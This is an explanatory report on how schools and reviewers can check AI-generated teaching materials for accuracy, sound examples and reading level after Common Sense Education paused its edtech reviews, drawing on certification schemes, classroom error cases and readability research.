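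In January 2026 Common Sense Education stopped writing and updating its edtech reviews, by then more than 3,000, and announced that it would remove them from its site in February. It called this a break and gave no reason. According to EdReports, the aim was to concentrate on AI risk assessments, which identify the products that pose the greatest dangers to children. In Tech & Learning's *Common Sense Education Will Pause Edtech Reviews Beginning February 2026*, Lisa Nielsen directs schools to the EdTech Index, a directory of products and the badges various organisations have awarded them. She cautions that a badge covers only what its issuer checked.

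The risk assessments do involve reading live output. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* describes researchers posing as different teenagers, using accounts set up for young people where possible. They often repeat prompts because a model's answers can vary. They rate the product on eight principles and test separately for severe harms, such as encouraging self-harm. A product must currently recognise at least 95 percent of clear statements that a child is in crisis. A severe harm that happens often enough determines the product's overall rating, regardless of its other results.

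Repeated testing suits live generation much better than reading page by page, but the assessments address different questions from a curriculum review. Two of the principles cover whether a product works and whether it spreads misinformation, but a teacher could not tell from a "minimal risk" rating whether a generated story practised the letter sounds taught that week. The assessments also focus on general chatbots and products that weren't designed for education, so many school reading tools may never be assessed. Some of the funding comes from companies whose products the institute assesses, although it says it has complete editorial independence.

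### Certificates and trials

Digital Promise, an education nonprofit, launched a certificate called Responsibly Designed AI in April 2025. A company sends in documents and the organisation's experts assess them. Digital Promise's *Responsibly Designed AI* sets five requirements:

- a public privacy policy
- a public data security policy
- records of how the company looks for and reduces bias, with two examples of bias it found and corrected
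- labels on AI-generated content that a user might think a person had written
- a way for teachers or other users to override at least one of the AI's decisions

The labels are useful because a teacher who knows that a word problem is AI-generated knows to check it. But no requirement covers accuracy, reading level or coherence, and assessors don't have to read a sample of the output. Digital Promise's *Responsibly Designed AI Certified Products* states that the certificate does not endorse the products or their efficacy and is meant to help schools decide which products to pilot.

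Two newer programs study what happens when pupils use the products. Boston University (2026) announced in March that its EVAL Collaborative had chosen Amira Learning, a tutor that listens to children read aloud, from 32 applicants. Researchers will test it in a randomised controlled trial, which uses chance to decide who gets the product and compares the results. Ola Ozernov-Palchik, the program's director, says fewer than 10 percent of AI tools in classrooms have been independently validated, but the announcement gives no source for the figure.

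Accelerate, an American grant-maker, places AI tools in public schools and pairs each tool with independent researchers. EDSI, a research group at the University of Maryland, reports that these researchers study usability, fit with the school day and pupils' early progress. Accelerate chose 11 organisations for its second round of year-long studies, according to Third Space Learning (2026), one of the 11. England is planning similar tests in schools, a minister said in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Schools* (2026).

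A good trial can show whether children learn more, which EdReports does not assess. But it is a poor way to find individual faults, because a class could still make good average progress in reading if one generated passage in a hundred taught something false. A trial also takes so long that the product may be running on a different model by the time the results come out.

### What reviewers could examine instead

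If a tutoring product writes a new page about the Moon's phases for each ten-year-old, reviewers can still examine the product and read a sample of its pages.

Reviewers could start with the generating system, which includes the model, the filters around it, and the company's arrangements for testing and complaints. This would show a school that checks exist and that somebody is responsible when they fail, but not whether the pages are any good. For example, a filter for violence will not stop a page that wrongly gives the Earth's shadow as the cause of the Moon's phases.

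The company also writes standing **instructions**, which go to the model with every request. An instruction might be to define new words or to keep sentences under 15 words. Reading the instructions would reveal design mistakes, such as an instruction to make a text easier only by shortening its sentences. But a model doesn't follow every instruction every time, and companies may refuse to share instructions that competitors could copy. EdReports has had similar trouble getting companies to take part. It wrote criteria for the tests that schools give during the year, then paused the project in 2023 because too few publishers would participate, according to EdReports' *Review Tools*.

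Some products give the model a **source library**, a set of approved texts to draw on. A team could review the library the way it reviews a textbook. If the library explains the phases correctly, the shadow mistake becomes much less likely. But the model can still add facts from elsewhere or introduce an error while simplifying. For example, it might say that the time between full moons is the time the Moon takes to circle the Earth, when it is about two days longer.

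The most direct evidence would come from a **test set**, a fixed list of requests whose outputs reviewers read and score. If the list had 200 requests, covering every topic and grade and some of the odd things children type, one person could read all the outputs in about 17 hours at five minutes a page. That is a small fraction of the time a curriculum review takes. The scores would estimate how often the product goes wrong and in what ways, but they would not guarantee the quality of any particular page a child sees later.

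If a company knows the requests in a test set, it can tune its product to do well on those requests and little else. Common Sense Media similarly argues that a company can raise its score on standard benchmarks without removing the underlying harm. Digital Promise leads a program to fund open datasets and benchmarks for education. These should help developers a great deal, but an independent reviewer would need to keep at least some requests secret.

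Reviewers would also want to see what real children had received, which can conflict with privacy. Only the pupil can see a Reading Coach story, and Microsoft says the stories aren't shared with the company. That protects the child, but it also stops reviewers from checking a month of stories for errors. A company could store the text without any link to the child, provided children couldn't type personal details into their requests.

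I would want a test set and a source library review for any product that writes for young children unsupervised, and would treat the other two as supporting evidence. A company's description of its safeguards mainly helps explain a failure after someone has found one.

### When the model changes

Companies often update AI models weekly or monthly, according to a report by the Texas television station KVIA on Common Sense Media's institute for testing them. A teaching product can change even if its maker does nothing, because it may run on a model that another company updates. How much this affects an earlier review depends on what the reviewers examined.

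| What reviewers examined | What still holds after the model changes |
|---|---|
| Generating system | The company's procedures, if it still follows them; not the description of the model |
| Instructions | The wording, but the new model may follow it differently |
| Source library | The review of the texts, but not of how the model uses them |
| Test set | The list of requests, but none of the scores |

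A better model can still make a product worse for children. For example, a new model might make fewer astronomy mistakes but write longer sentences, which would make the Moon page too hard for half the class. Reviewers should therefore repeat the whole test set, not just the part that the update was meant to improve. If the model changed every month, 17 hours of reading each time would take one reader about 200 hours a year, more than an EdReports reviewer spends on a three-grade series. A language model that scores outputs against a rubric could do some of this reading, and Learning Commons already offers such evaluators to developers.

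Existing schemes mostly don't deal with updates. Digital Promise's certificate lasts two years, and its published requirements don't include a new check when a product switches models. In England, the Department for Education's *Generative AI Product Safety Expectations* asked companies to test new versions or models before release, but only for safety, so a company could comply without checking whether the text had become harder to read.

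A school could also ask for a contract that includes the name and version of the model, notice before it changes, and new test results before pupils use the updated product. Many AI providers let customers stay on a fixed version for a while, which would give reviewers time to test the new one. Disclosing the model's name and version should be the easiest of these requests to meet, yet many of the companies that EdReports examined did not readily disclose even the name.

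## Checking facts, answers and pictures

Anyone checking a generated page, whether a teacher with one worksheet or a review team with a test set, needs to know which errors to expect. Any child would notice some of them, but most teachers would miss others because every sentence on the page is true.

### The Louisville planner

In August 2026 Farnsley Middle School in Louisville, Kentucky, gave its pupils a printed planner with a map of the United States that labelled Kentucky "Venecky", Louisiana "Lookoong" and Illinois "Vitoiis". One boy noticed on the first day of school and told his mother, Stacey Morris. She then found a distorted periodic table and unreadable phases of the Moon, according to *'Venecky' instead of Kentucky* (2026), the first report on the case by WDRB, a local television station. Administrators warned teachers of a "LOT of mistakes" on pages 19 to 36 and told them to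 have pupils tear those pages out.

The school designed the planner itself, and the district printed it at a cost of more than $3,000, according to records described in WDRB's *New records show Farnsley Middle School designed seemingly AI-generated agenda*. Only three schools in the district printed their own planners, and the rest used an outside vendor. The district called the case isolated and said it did not involve the process for instructional materials. This defence is weak because the pages covered geography, chemistry and astronomy, and a pupil might well have used them to look something up. Because they were in a planner, they got less checking than a textbook page on the same subjects.

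Nobody has confirmed that AI made the pages, and according to Salon's *Welcome to Venecky?* (2026), the district hasn't said whether anyone used AI or who produced them. The errors look very much like an image generator's, because a person copying a map might misspell Illinois but would be unlikely to start it with a V. That same month, a trainer in Charleston, South Carolina, asked an AI tool for a world map in front of teachers and principals, and the tool labeled Mali "Mail", Egypt "Sopth" and Libya "Africa" (Gecker and Bynum, *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy*, 2026).

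An image generator typically draws a map, including its lettering, to resemble the maps it trained on, instead of placing names from a list. The best current generators spell much better than older ones, but a school may be using a weaker one built into another product.

### Errors that are harder to see

Parents in Houston complained about errors in school classwork in September 2026. According to KTRH's *As Schools Lean on Ai, HISD Parents Find ‘Misinformation’ in School Classwork* (2026), a local radio station's summary of an earlier report, a map had misspelled or invented places, characters' names changed partway through a story, and the animals in one illustration didn't look right. KTRH doesn't say how many pages had errors, so it is unclear how common they were.

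A picture can be wrong even if it contains no words. Chalkbeat's Ann Schimke mentions a poster, sold on the lesson marketplace Teachers Pay Teachers, that showed the inventor of the potato chip as a firefighter in a gas mask. Another product there was an alphabet worksheet with a letter missing. A reader who checks only what is on the page could miss that error, because everything printed there may be correct.

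An answer key may give the wrong answer, two of the choices may be correct, or the question may have no answer, like the one that asked why a character disliked soccer when the character never played it. Teachers also found wrong keys in Texas's Bluebonnet curriculum, so the problem is not unique to AI.

A model can also invent a source. For example, a history worksheet might quote a letter that nobody wrote, or recommend a book that doesn't exist. Models that search the web do this less often, but they can still link to a real page that doesn't support the claim. A teacher can catch an invented book by looking it up in a library catalogue, but has to read a linked page to check that it supports the claim.

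A false idea sometimes comes from the teacher's request. Common Sense Media's researchers asked AI assistants for teachers about the debunked claim that Haitian immigrants were eating pets in Ohio. *Research highlights areas of concern with AI teacher assistants*, a summary by the California School Boards Association, says that neither Khanmigo nor MagicSchool pointed out that the claim was false. Both suggested lessons connecting the claim to economic conditions and food insecurity. A fact-checker could confirm every figure in such a lesson and still leave the false premise in place.

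### Minecraft and the circle

An example can also teach the wrong idea without containing a false statement. In *Should there be a teacher in-the-loop?*, Walkington, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied seven middle school mathematics teachers who used ChatGPT (GPT-4o) to rewrite problems from Illustrative Mathematics, a free published curriculum, around their pupils' interests. The teachers assigned the new versions to 521 pupils. For a lesson on circles, radius and diameter, the AI suggested Minecraft, a video game in which players build with cubes. Aniefuna points out in *What Happens When AI Suggests Minecraft for a Lesson on Circles?* that the game has no true circles, although players can build rough ones out of blocks.

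An activity can give pupils good evidence against what the lesson is trying to teach. Suppose a pupil in a lesson on pi builds a blocky circle 30 blocks wide and carefully measures around its edge. Every step along the edge goes left, right, up or down, so the full trip is 30 blocks in each direction, or 120 in total. Dividing 120 by the width gives 4, but a real circle gives pi, about 3.14. Building a bigger circle doesn't help, because the answer is always 4.

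Walkington and colleagues draw on earlier research to judge such examples by whether the event would really happen, whether the numbers are realistic, and whether anyone would measure those quantities. A problem about how a pupil's Instagram followers change over time does well on these criteria because pupils watch that number. They have less reason to care about Instagram's revenue.

Teachers may find it hard to apply these questions to interests they don't share. Some teachers in the study asked ChatGPT to name popular streamers on Twitch, a live video site, and whether children still eat Takis, a brand of snack. They relied on the model for the facts they were least able to check. Their pupils could have checked these facts easily, which is a good reason to show a problem to a few pupils before giving it to everyone.

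### Writing only from a vetted source

The best way to reduce false statements is to have the model write only from approved texts, as products with a source library do. The teacher or the product finds the relevant passages, puts them into the request, and asks the model to say which passage supports each sentence, so that a reader can check the sentence against the passage. Oak National Academy, which publishes free lessons for schools in England, has its lesson assistant draw on its own library in this way. The seven teachers did something similar by starting from published problems instead of asking the model for new ones, and Walkington advises teachers not to stray too far from vetted materials.

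Checking each sentence against the source catches many invented facts, because a sentence with no supporting passage stands out. It won't catch errors in the source itself, and the model can still introduce errors while simplifying.

Changing the setting of a vetted problem while keeping its mathematics can produce a problem that makes no sense. If 17 litres of paint fill 4 equal cans, each can holds 4.25 litres. If the new version has 17 pupils sharing 4 taxis equally, the same calculation puts 4.25 pupils in each taxi, which is impossible.

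### Testing one claim at a time

A long sentence can be mostly true, which makes it hard to mark right or wrong. Fact-checkers deal with this by splitting it into single claims. Take a sentence that might appear in a reading passage: "Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin walked on the Moon in 1969, and the Moon always shows us the same side because it doesn't spin." It contains five claims:

- Armstrong walked on the Moon in 1969.
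- Aldrin walked on the Moon in 1969.
- The Moon always shows us the same side.
- The Moon doesn't spin.
- The Moon shows us the same side because it doesn't spin.

The last two are false. The Moon does spin, once in each trip around the Earth, which keeps the same side facing us. A reader who judged the sentence as a whole might have missed the errors, since the part about the astronauts is right.

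A language model can split the text into separate claims. A search program then looks for evidence on each claim in an encyclopedia or an approved library, and a model marks the claim as supported, contradicted or not found. An editor needs to read only the claims marked contradicted or not found. This works well for dates, names, quantities and definitions. It also catches many invented sources, since a book that doesn't exist will probably be marked "not found".

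Claim checking misses false ideas that true claims suggest when read together. Suppose a passage says, "The Earth can cast a shadow on the Moon. Over a month, the Moon seems to change shape." Both sentences are true, but many children will conclude that the shadow causes the phases. Claim checking also misses omissions, such as the absent letter of the alphabet, and poor examples, such as the Minecraft circle.

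False alarms are another problem. Children's writers simplify on purpose, and a strict checker may object to "mammals give birth to live young" because the platypus lays eggs. Suppose a book has 5,000 statements, of which 5 are wrong, and a checker finds 4 of those but also objects to 2 percent of the true ones. The editor then gets about 104 warnings, only 4 of them real. After dismissing 50 false warnings in a row, the editor may well dismiss a real one.

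Jean Burk, an author of college-preparation books, told KTRH that she recommends a simpler check, which is to ask the AI a second or third time to audit its own work. This takes little effort and will catch some mistakes. But if the model has learned a common misconception, it will probably miss the error when it checks the page. Checking against an outside source is much more reliable, and using a different model is somewhat more reliable.

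### Recomputing the answers

Mathematics answers are easier to check than most facts, because a program can work them out again. The checker turns each question into a calculation, runs it, and compares the result with the answer key. Suppose children must find the circumference of a pizza 30 centimetres across, and the key gives 188.4 centimetres. The program multiplies 30 by 3.14 and gets 94.2. The answer in the key is exactly twice that, which suggests that its author mistook the diameter for the radius.

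For multiple-choice questions, the program can test every option and report a question that has no correct answer or more than one. A developer can also have code choose the numbers and calculate the answer key before the model writes the story around them. The key then can't contain an arithmetic mistake, although the story may still not match it.

The weak step is usually translating the words into a calculation, which a language model normally does. If the wording is ambiguous, the model may interpret it the same way the question-writer did, and the program will confirm an answer that many pupils could reasonably dispute. Having two models translate the question separately helps, because a disagreement between them suggests that the wording is unclear.

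Recomputing an answer also doesn't show whether the problem is a good one. If the pizza became a Minecraft circle 30 blocks wide, the program would still get 94.2 and mark the answer key correct, but a pupil counting around the edge would get 120.

### Checking pictures

Software that reads the words in an image could have caught "Venecky" on the Louisville map in seconds by comparing each label with a list of the 50 states. The same method works for the 118 elements of the periodic table, and counting the labels would show whether any were missing.

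On the Charleston map, an ordinary spellchecker would catch "Sopth" but accept "Mail" and "Africa", because both are real words. A list of countries would catch all three, but it wouldn't catch a correct name in the wrong place. The disputed Bluebonnet map, for example, put Houston beside the Florida panhandle. To catch that kind of error, the checker also has to compare positions with a reference map.

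Pictures without labels are harder to check. An AI model that can interpret images could describe the picture, and a person or another model could compare the description with the caption. This should catch obvious mismatches, such as a firefighter in a poster about the potato chip. The method is less reliable for scientific details, such as which side of a half Moon is bright or how many legs an insect has. A person who knows the subject can usually check these quickly.

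Some pictures are better made without an image generator. Maps, periodic tables, number lines and bar charts have exact contents, so ordinary software can draw them from data. A school can also print a map from an atlas publisher or a government website. That would have been far less trouble for Farnsley than checking a generated one.

### The expert's reading

A subject expert can catch errors that every automatic check misses, such as two true sentences that together suggest a false cause. Experts can also tell whether a simplification is harmless or will cause trouble in a later grade. But they are the slowest check. At 20 seconds a statement, a book of 5,000 statements would take about 28 hours to read. Expert review is reasonable for a textbook but not for worksheets a teacher makes in an evening.

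Walkington and colleagues cite two studies, from 2024 and 2026, which suggest that teachers can struggle to find mistakes in problems written by language models. Fluent wording probably makes the mistakes harder to spot. Common Sense Media's researchers found that the AI assistants they studied produced professional-looking slides that could contain inaccurate material, and that many platforms made it too easy to send such material to a class without review.

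It therefore makes sense to run the easy checks first and save the expert's time for problems those checks can't catch. Any adult could have spotted "Venecky" by opening the planner, so there was no need for a geographer to find it.

### What researchers have measured

Schools would most like to know what share of generated items are wrong, but research from 2025 and 2026 doesn't give a good answer. Researchers more often rate quality on a scale or ask teachers to comment on problems.

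In *COGENT*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2025) had three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemma 2, write science passages for grades 1 to 5. Some requests included detailed curriculum goals and limits on vocabulary and sentence length, and others were plainer. The team compared the results with each other and with 50 passages by human authors. One measure combined factual correctness with readability, coherence and how engaging the passage was. On this measure, passages from the plainer requests averaged 4.76 out of 5 and those from the detailed requests 4.81, a difference small enough to be chance. The team judged the passages from detailed requests to be as good as the human ones or better.

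These are good scores, but they don't show how many passages contained an error. An average of 4.8 for correctness could mean that one passage in five had a small slip and scored 4, or that one in twenty was badly wrong and scored 1, with the rest perfect. A school could accept the first case but should worry about the second. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the automatic scoring, including of passages it had written, so it may have missed some of its own mistakes. The team also used human experts.

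*Mathematics Teachers Interactions with a Multi-Agent System for Personalized Problem Generation* (2026) describes a tool in which separate AI agents handle different aspects of a problem, such as its readability. Teachers who used it found few mathematical mistakes, but they edited some problems for clarity and vocabulary before pupils saw them. The researchers think such edits may still need a teacher. The low number of reported mistakes is encouraging, but other research suggests that teachers overlook mistakes, so the problems may have contained more than they reported.

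Journalists look for failures, so their reports don't show how often they occur. A reporter for the technology site 404 Media found poorly constructed AI-generated lesson plans at Alpha School, a private network that relies heavily on AI, according to Texas Public Radio's *Investigation finds faulty lesson plans and unhappy students* (2026). That is a reason to check the network's lessons, but it doesn't show how they compare with an average teacher's.

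Newer models have improved unevenly. The mathematics researchers say that current models are considerably better at readability, and they have moved their tool to the more capable GPT-5.2. Models released since then should be better still at facts and arithmetic. Models have improved less at choosing examples that fit the mathematics. The same researchers say they still need better ways to make problems authentic, and Education Week reported in May 2026 that AI often struggles to write questions that reflect how people really use mathematics. An error rate measured on GPT-4o therefore probably overstates the errors in today's answer keys, but the Minecraft problem may still be typical.

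### Small error rates add up

Even a very accurate model will produce many faulty worksheets if teachers use it often enough. Suppose each item on a worksheet is right 98 percent of the time and mistakes occur independently. The chance that all 20 items are right is 0.98 to the 20th power, or about 67 percent, so about a third of the worksheets would contain at least one error. A teacher who used five a week for a 36-week school year would hand out 180 worksheets, and about 60 of them would contain a mistake.

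Books are longer, so they need a much higher standard. The table applies the same calculation to a 20-item worksheet and a book with 5,000 checkable statements.

| Accuracy of each item | Worksheets with an error | Expected errors in the book | Chance the book has none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 33% | 100 | Almost zero |
| 99% | 18% | 50 | Almost zero |
| 99.9% | 2% | 5 | 0.7% |
| 99.99% | 0.2% | 0.5 | 61% |
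| 99.999% | 0.02% | 0.05 | 95% |

Mistakes are not really independent. A model that handles negative numbers badly may get four questions wrong on one worksheet and none on the next nine. At 98 percent accuracy, 100 worksheets with 2,000 items in total would contain 40 wrong items on average. If the errors always came in fours, they would affect only 10 worksheets, instead of the 33 expected if errors were independent. A teacher would notice these clusters more easily, but the pupils who got one of the 10 worksheets would be worse off.

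If a check removes 80 percent of the errors, the accuracy of each item rises from 98 to 99.6 percent, and the share of worksheets with an error falls from 33 to about 8 percent. A second check that removes 80 percent of the remaining errors would bring the share below 2 percent, but it must catch errors that the first check misses. Two models with the same misconception may both accept the same wrong answer, while a calculation and a teacher's review are much less likely to miss the same error.

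Texas requires textbooks to be free from factual error, which is almost impossible to guarantee. A book of about 5,000 statements that is 99.9 percent accurate would have about five errors. For a 95 percent chance of no errors, the error rate could be no higher than about one in 100,000 statements. Human publishers don't reach that standard either, as the thousands of mistakes in the Texas history books of the early 1990s showed. In practice, the rule requires publishers to find and fix errors.

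That duty does more good for a textbook than for a worksheet. If a teacher reports a wrong date in a textbook, the publisher can correct it for every school that uses the book. Correcting an error in a worksheet that a teacher generated helps one class, and the model may make the same mistake for another teacher. A self-published children's encyclopedia could have as many statements as a textbook, but its buyers may have nobody to report an error to.

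## Matching a text to a child's reading level

A fully accurate page can still be too hard for the child reading it. Publishers have estimated difficulty with formulas since the 1940s, and software now applies them in a fraction of a second, so reading level is the quickest of the four qualities to check. But the formulas measure only part of what makes a text hard, and a language model can meet a target score without making the text any easier to understand.

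### How the formulas work

The best known is the Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The first part of the formula grows with sentence length and the second with word length. Subtracting 15.59 puts the result on the scale of American school grades, where 0 is roughly kindergarten. One extra syllable in every word adds 11.8 grades, as much as about 30 extra words in every sentence.

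The sentence "Photosynthesis converts light energy into chemical energy" has 7 words and 19 syllables, so the Flesch-Kincaid grade level formula gives 2.73 + 32.03 − 15.59, or about grade 19. That is seven years past the end of high school, although many twelve-year-olds learn this sentence. "The sun is made of ice" has six one-syllable words and scores 2.34 + 11.8 − 15.59, or about −1.5, which is easier than kindergarten. "The sun is made of gas" gets the same score, because the formula uses only counts of words, sentences and syllables. A good readability score therefore doesn't show that a text is accurate.

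Both scores are extreme because a single sentence gives the formula very little to average. Over a long text, the score settles at a level that depends heavily on the topic. Ehara (2026), in *Flesch-Kincaid Readability Depends Only on the Topic Distribution in Long Texts*, used the topics in one half of a document to predict the score of the other half. The correlation was 0.78 in one standard collection of English texts and 0.88 in another, where 1 would be a perfect match. A passage about photosynthesis will therefore tend to score higher than a story about a lost dog, even if the same person writes both.

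Syllables are also a crude guide to whether a child knows a word. Most five-year-olds know "elephant", and few adults could define "flux". The Spache formula, meant for readers up to about third grade, uses a list of familiar words instead:

grade = 0.141 × (words ÷ sentences) + 0.086 × (percentage of unfamiliar words) + 0.839

The sentence about ice scores 1.7 if all its words are on the list. If the list lacks "photosynthesis", "converts", "energy" and "chemical", then five of the seven words in the other sentence are unfamiliar and it scores 8.0, which is 11 grades below its Flesch-Kincaid result. Neither score is very reliable. Because the formula was built for young children, a score of 8.0 shows only that the sentence is far too hard for them.

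The Dale-Chall formula works similarly for older pupils, using a list of about 3,000 words that most fourth-graders know. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), a study of how models treat people in different occupations, pairs a list of this kind with Flesch-Kincaid because the two measure different aspects of difficulty.

Many American schools use the Lexile scale, which rates a text by the length of its sentences and by how often its words appear in a very large collection of writing. A reading test can place a child on the same scale, so a teacher can compare the two scores. In the textbook and classroom passages about science that Liu and colleagues collected, the average Lexile score was 430 in grade 1, 605 in grade 3 and 920 in grade 5. Grade labels are imprecise, however. *Simplifying Middle-Grade Texts Using AI Extensions*, a 2026 conference study, used eighth-grade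 texts that scored 900 to 1150, a range that includes the average score of the fifth-grade science passages.

### What a rubric adds

A person can judge difficulties that readability formulas don't measure. "The classroom was a zoo" has a Flesch-Kincaid score of 0.5, but a six-year-old may take it literally. "The Senate tabled the bill" scores about 3, but an eight-year-old who can pronounce every word may not understand it. Schools often judge such difficulties with a qualitative rubric, a written guide for rating a text on its layers of meaning, its structure, the clarity of its language and the background knowledge it assumes.

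Rubrics take time, and two careful readers can disagree. Software has started to do some of the work. Learning Commons (2026), for example, offers a tool that rates how much interpretation a text demands. Language models are also fairly good at judging overall difficulty. In *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment*, Grossman and Chen tested ten open models on 14 collections of texts, and their method beat earlier ones on 13. None of the methods they compared needs training on graded examples, so a teacher or small company without such examples could use them.

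### Hitting the score without easing the idea

Suppose a teacher asks for a simpler version of this sentence: "The Moon seems to change shape because we see more or less of its sunlit half." It has 16 words and 18 syllables, which gives it a Flesch-Kincaid grade level of 3.9. A model that has to reach kindergarten level could write, "The Moon seems to change shape. The Sun lights half of it. We see some of that half."

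All 18 words now have one syllable, and each sentence has six words. The score falls to −1.5, the same as for the example about the sun made of ice. But the word "because" is gone, so the child must now work out that the last two sentences explain the first. The hard part, picturing a lit ball from different sides, is no easier. Shortening sentences helps children who lose their way in long ones, but for others it removes the words that link a cause to its effect.

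Many people who rate simplified texts notice that a concept can remain too hard for a child even when the wording is clear. In *Classroom AI*, Oh, Whang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions at six levels, from first grade to adult, and asked adults to rate the answers. One participant found an explanation of a computer-networking term for the youngest group clear, but wrote that "lower elementary students will struggle with the concept itself". The team accepts the criticism and says its method doesn't fully deal with hard concepts.

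*Simplifying Middle-Grade Texts* found a similar loss on a larger scale. The study used Brisk Teaching, an AI browser extension, to rewrite 150 eighth-grade texts for sixth and fourth grade. The words became easier and more concrete, but sentences repeated less of what came before and referred back to it less often, which probably makes a text harder to follow.

A readability formula takes almost no compute to run, so a product could score each draft and send it back for rewriting until it reached the target. This would prevent most of the cases in the research below where a text missed its target score. It would also push the model harder toward whatever edits change the score most easily, so someone would still need to read a sample to check that the texts make sense.

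### How far models miss the requested level

*Can Artificial Intelligence Tools Generate Text That is Useful for Reading Practice?* (2025), a study led by Linling Shen at the University of Texas at Austin, tested whether six AI tools could write at a requested reading level. The tools included versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and only one, Diffit, had been built for teachers. The team asked for passages at third-grade and ninth-grade level and measured the results with Lexile and with Coh-Metrix, a program that also looks at features such as how closely sentences connect.

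The passages for both grades were several grade levels too hard, according to Schwartz's *Using AI-Generated Text in Reading Class?* (2026). Shen, who has kept working on the problem, told Schwartz that the models are more accurate now. She gets decent results by specifying the grade, how often particular words should appear and which words to define, and says this works much better than just asking for a grade-level text.

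Liu and colleagues also found that models wrote above the requested grade level, especially for the youngest children. When the three 2024 models they tested received only a grade, a topic and a word count, the passages for grades 1 and 2 came out about 2.5 grades too hard. Detailed requests that also set a Flesch-Kincaid target brought the passages much closer to the requested grade.

Part of this gain is unsurprising, because the team named the formula in the request and then scored the results with it. The drop in the number of different words is more convincing, because neither request mentioned variety of words. In second-grade passages, the models used an average of 111 different words after a plain request and 101 after a detailed one, which is closer to the human writers' average of 88. The human writers also missed their targets, with passages slightly above the intended grade.

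The 2.5-grade gap barely showed in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings, even though they partly covered how easy the passages were to read. Either the formulas exaggerated the difficulty or the model's ratings were a poor measure of what a six-year-old can read. Both are plausible, so a school shouldn't rely on either measure alone.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Generating Expository Elementary Science Text*, another 2026 conference study, tested Claude 3.7, ChatGPT 4o, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek on writing texts about sound waves (grade 1), tornadoes (grade 3) and the solar system (grade 5). None produced a suitable first-grade text. Gemini also exceeded the requested length by 46 to 67 percent, and length matters as much as hard words for a six-year-old. The study covered only 24 texts, two per model at each grade, so it is better evidence of the models' shared failure at first grade than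 of which model is best.

Models probably struggle with early grades because their training data contains so little writing for them. To build *EDUADAPT* (2025), a set of 47,734 science questions with answers, each labelled by grade, Naeem, El Mekki and Abdul-Mageed had a model sort 122,005 Wikipedia passages by grade. The model assigned only about 14 percent to grades 1 to 5.

They then gave the test questions to nine open models, telling each one the pupil's grade. Three other language models marked the written answers from 1 to 10 on qualities such as accuracy and fit to the grade. The table shows the results for Mistral-Small-24B, which had the highest marks for written answers in every grade band. The last column shows three human reviewers' marks for a sample of the benchmark's own questions and answers.

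| Grades | Written answers (out of 10) | Multiple choice (% right) | Reviewers' marks for the benchmark itself (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 6.2 | 86 | 7.7 |
| 3–5 | 7.1 | 86 | 8.0 |
| 6–8 | 7.7 | 81 | 8.1 |
| 9–12 | 8.4 | 86 | 8.9 |

The model picked the right answer about as often for the youngest pupils as for the oldest, but its written answers for the youngest were much worse. This looks like a problem with explaining rather than knowledge. However, the reviewers also gave the early-grade material the lowest marks, so some of the gap may come from weak reference answers in the benchmark. When Naeem and colleagues read a few of Mistral's replies for young children, they found suitably simple language with invented details, so a low mark doesn't always mean that the wording was too hard.

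### Training models to write for one grade

A developer can train a model on examples written at a given grade level instead of asking for that level each time. Oh and colleagues generated 54 answers to each question, varying the grade, word difficulty and maximum sentence length. They then sorted the answers by grade using seven readability formulas, divided into three groups with one vote each, and trained a separate copy of GPT-4o mini for each of six levels.

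The trained models reached the intended level 35.64 percentage points more often than models that only had instructions. They did similarly well on an eighth formula that the team had kept out of the training, but this is a weak independent check because that formula also relies on word and sentence length. Better evidence comes from a test in which adults ranked six answers by difficulty. Their order agreed closely with the intended one (a rank correlation of 0.76), but no children took part.

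In *Children's English Reading Story Generation via Supervised Fine-Tuning of Compact LLMs*, Qian Shen, Gilda and colleagues (2026) tried this with much smaller models, which a school could run without paying for each story. They had GPT-4o and the large open model Llama 3.3 each write ten stories for every lesson in a 129-lesson phonics program for kindergarten to grade 2. They then used the resulting 2,580 stories to fine-tune three small models.

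The team measured difficulty with the Spache formula and treated a score below 3 as roughly second-grade level. GPT-4o's stories averaged 3.3 and the large Llama's 2.5. The best small model scored 2.3 after training that gave more weight to stories with good scores. Another small model, trained with a simpler method, scored 4.1, so training on the right kind of text did not guarantee a good result.

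The figure of 2.3 warrants caution. The Spache score was one of the five measures that decided which stories counted most in training, so the model was trained partly on the measure used to test it. The researchers also tested it on the lessons it had trained on, and no teacher or child rated the stories. A kindergartner needs text much easier than 2.3, but the formula leaves little room for lower scores, since even six-word sentences made entirely of familiar words score 1.7.

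Reading the stories showed that they kept reusing the same names and things, including Sam, Pam, mats, pigs and farms, which the difficulty scores had missed. The small models had learned this repetition from the stories they trained on. A class could enjoy one such story, but thirty might be too repetitive.

### MagicSchool's test of its own tools

The largest set of numbers calls for some caution because it comes from a company that sells these tools. *How we evaluate and improve grade-level alignment in MagicSchool* (2026), by Rohlfs and O'Keefe, two of the company's employees, responds to an outside analysis of its generator for informational texts. The analysts requested third-grade content 100 times and found that 66 percent of the results were at the right level. The rate was 87 percent for social studies and 35 percent for science.

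MagicSchool repeated the exercise with nine tools and about 12,000 evaluations, running each request several times, and accepted that the outside finding was broadly right. Other tools for pupils did better, at 70 to 100 percent, and texts that missed were usually one grade band too high. The company ran this test itself and included improved requests, so a teacher who types one quick line may get worse results. Still, it published an unflattering result about its own product, which few competitors seem to have done.

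MagicSchool then added rules to its tools' standing instructions. For kindergarten to grade 2, sentences should have 8 to 10 words, mostly of one syllable. For grades 3 to 5, they should have 12 to 15 words, with limits on longer words. The company reports better results in both subjects after the change.

Science is still the hard case, as some arithmetic shows. To score about grade 3 on Flesch-Kincaid, a 12-word sentence can have no more than 14 syllables. Eleven one-syllable words and "energy" use all 14. A passage on energy can't avoid the word, so the writer has to use shorter sentences elsewhere or accept a higher score. Accepting the higher score is often better for the child, provided the passage explains the word.

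### Checking decodable text word by word

Decodable text needs a stricter check than any of these, because no formula can measure whether a passage uses only letter patterns the class has learned. "Monkey" is a familiar two-syllable word, but a child who knows only the basic sound of each letter will stumble over both of its vowel sounds.

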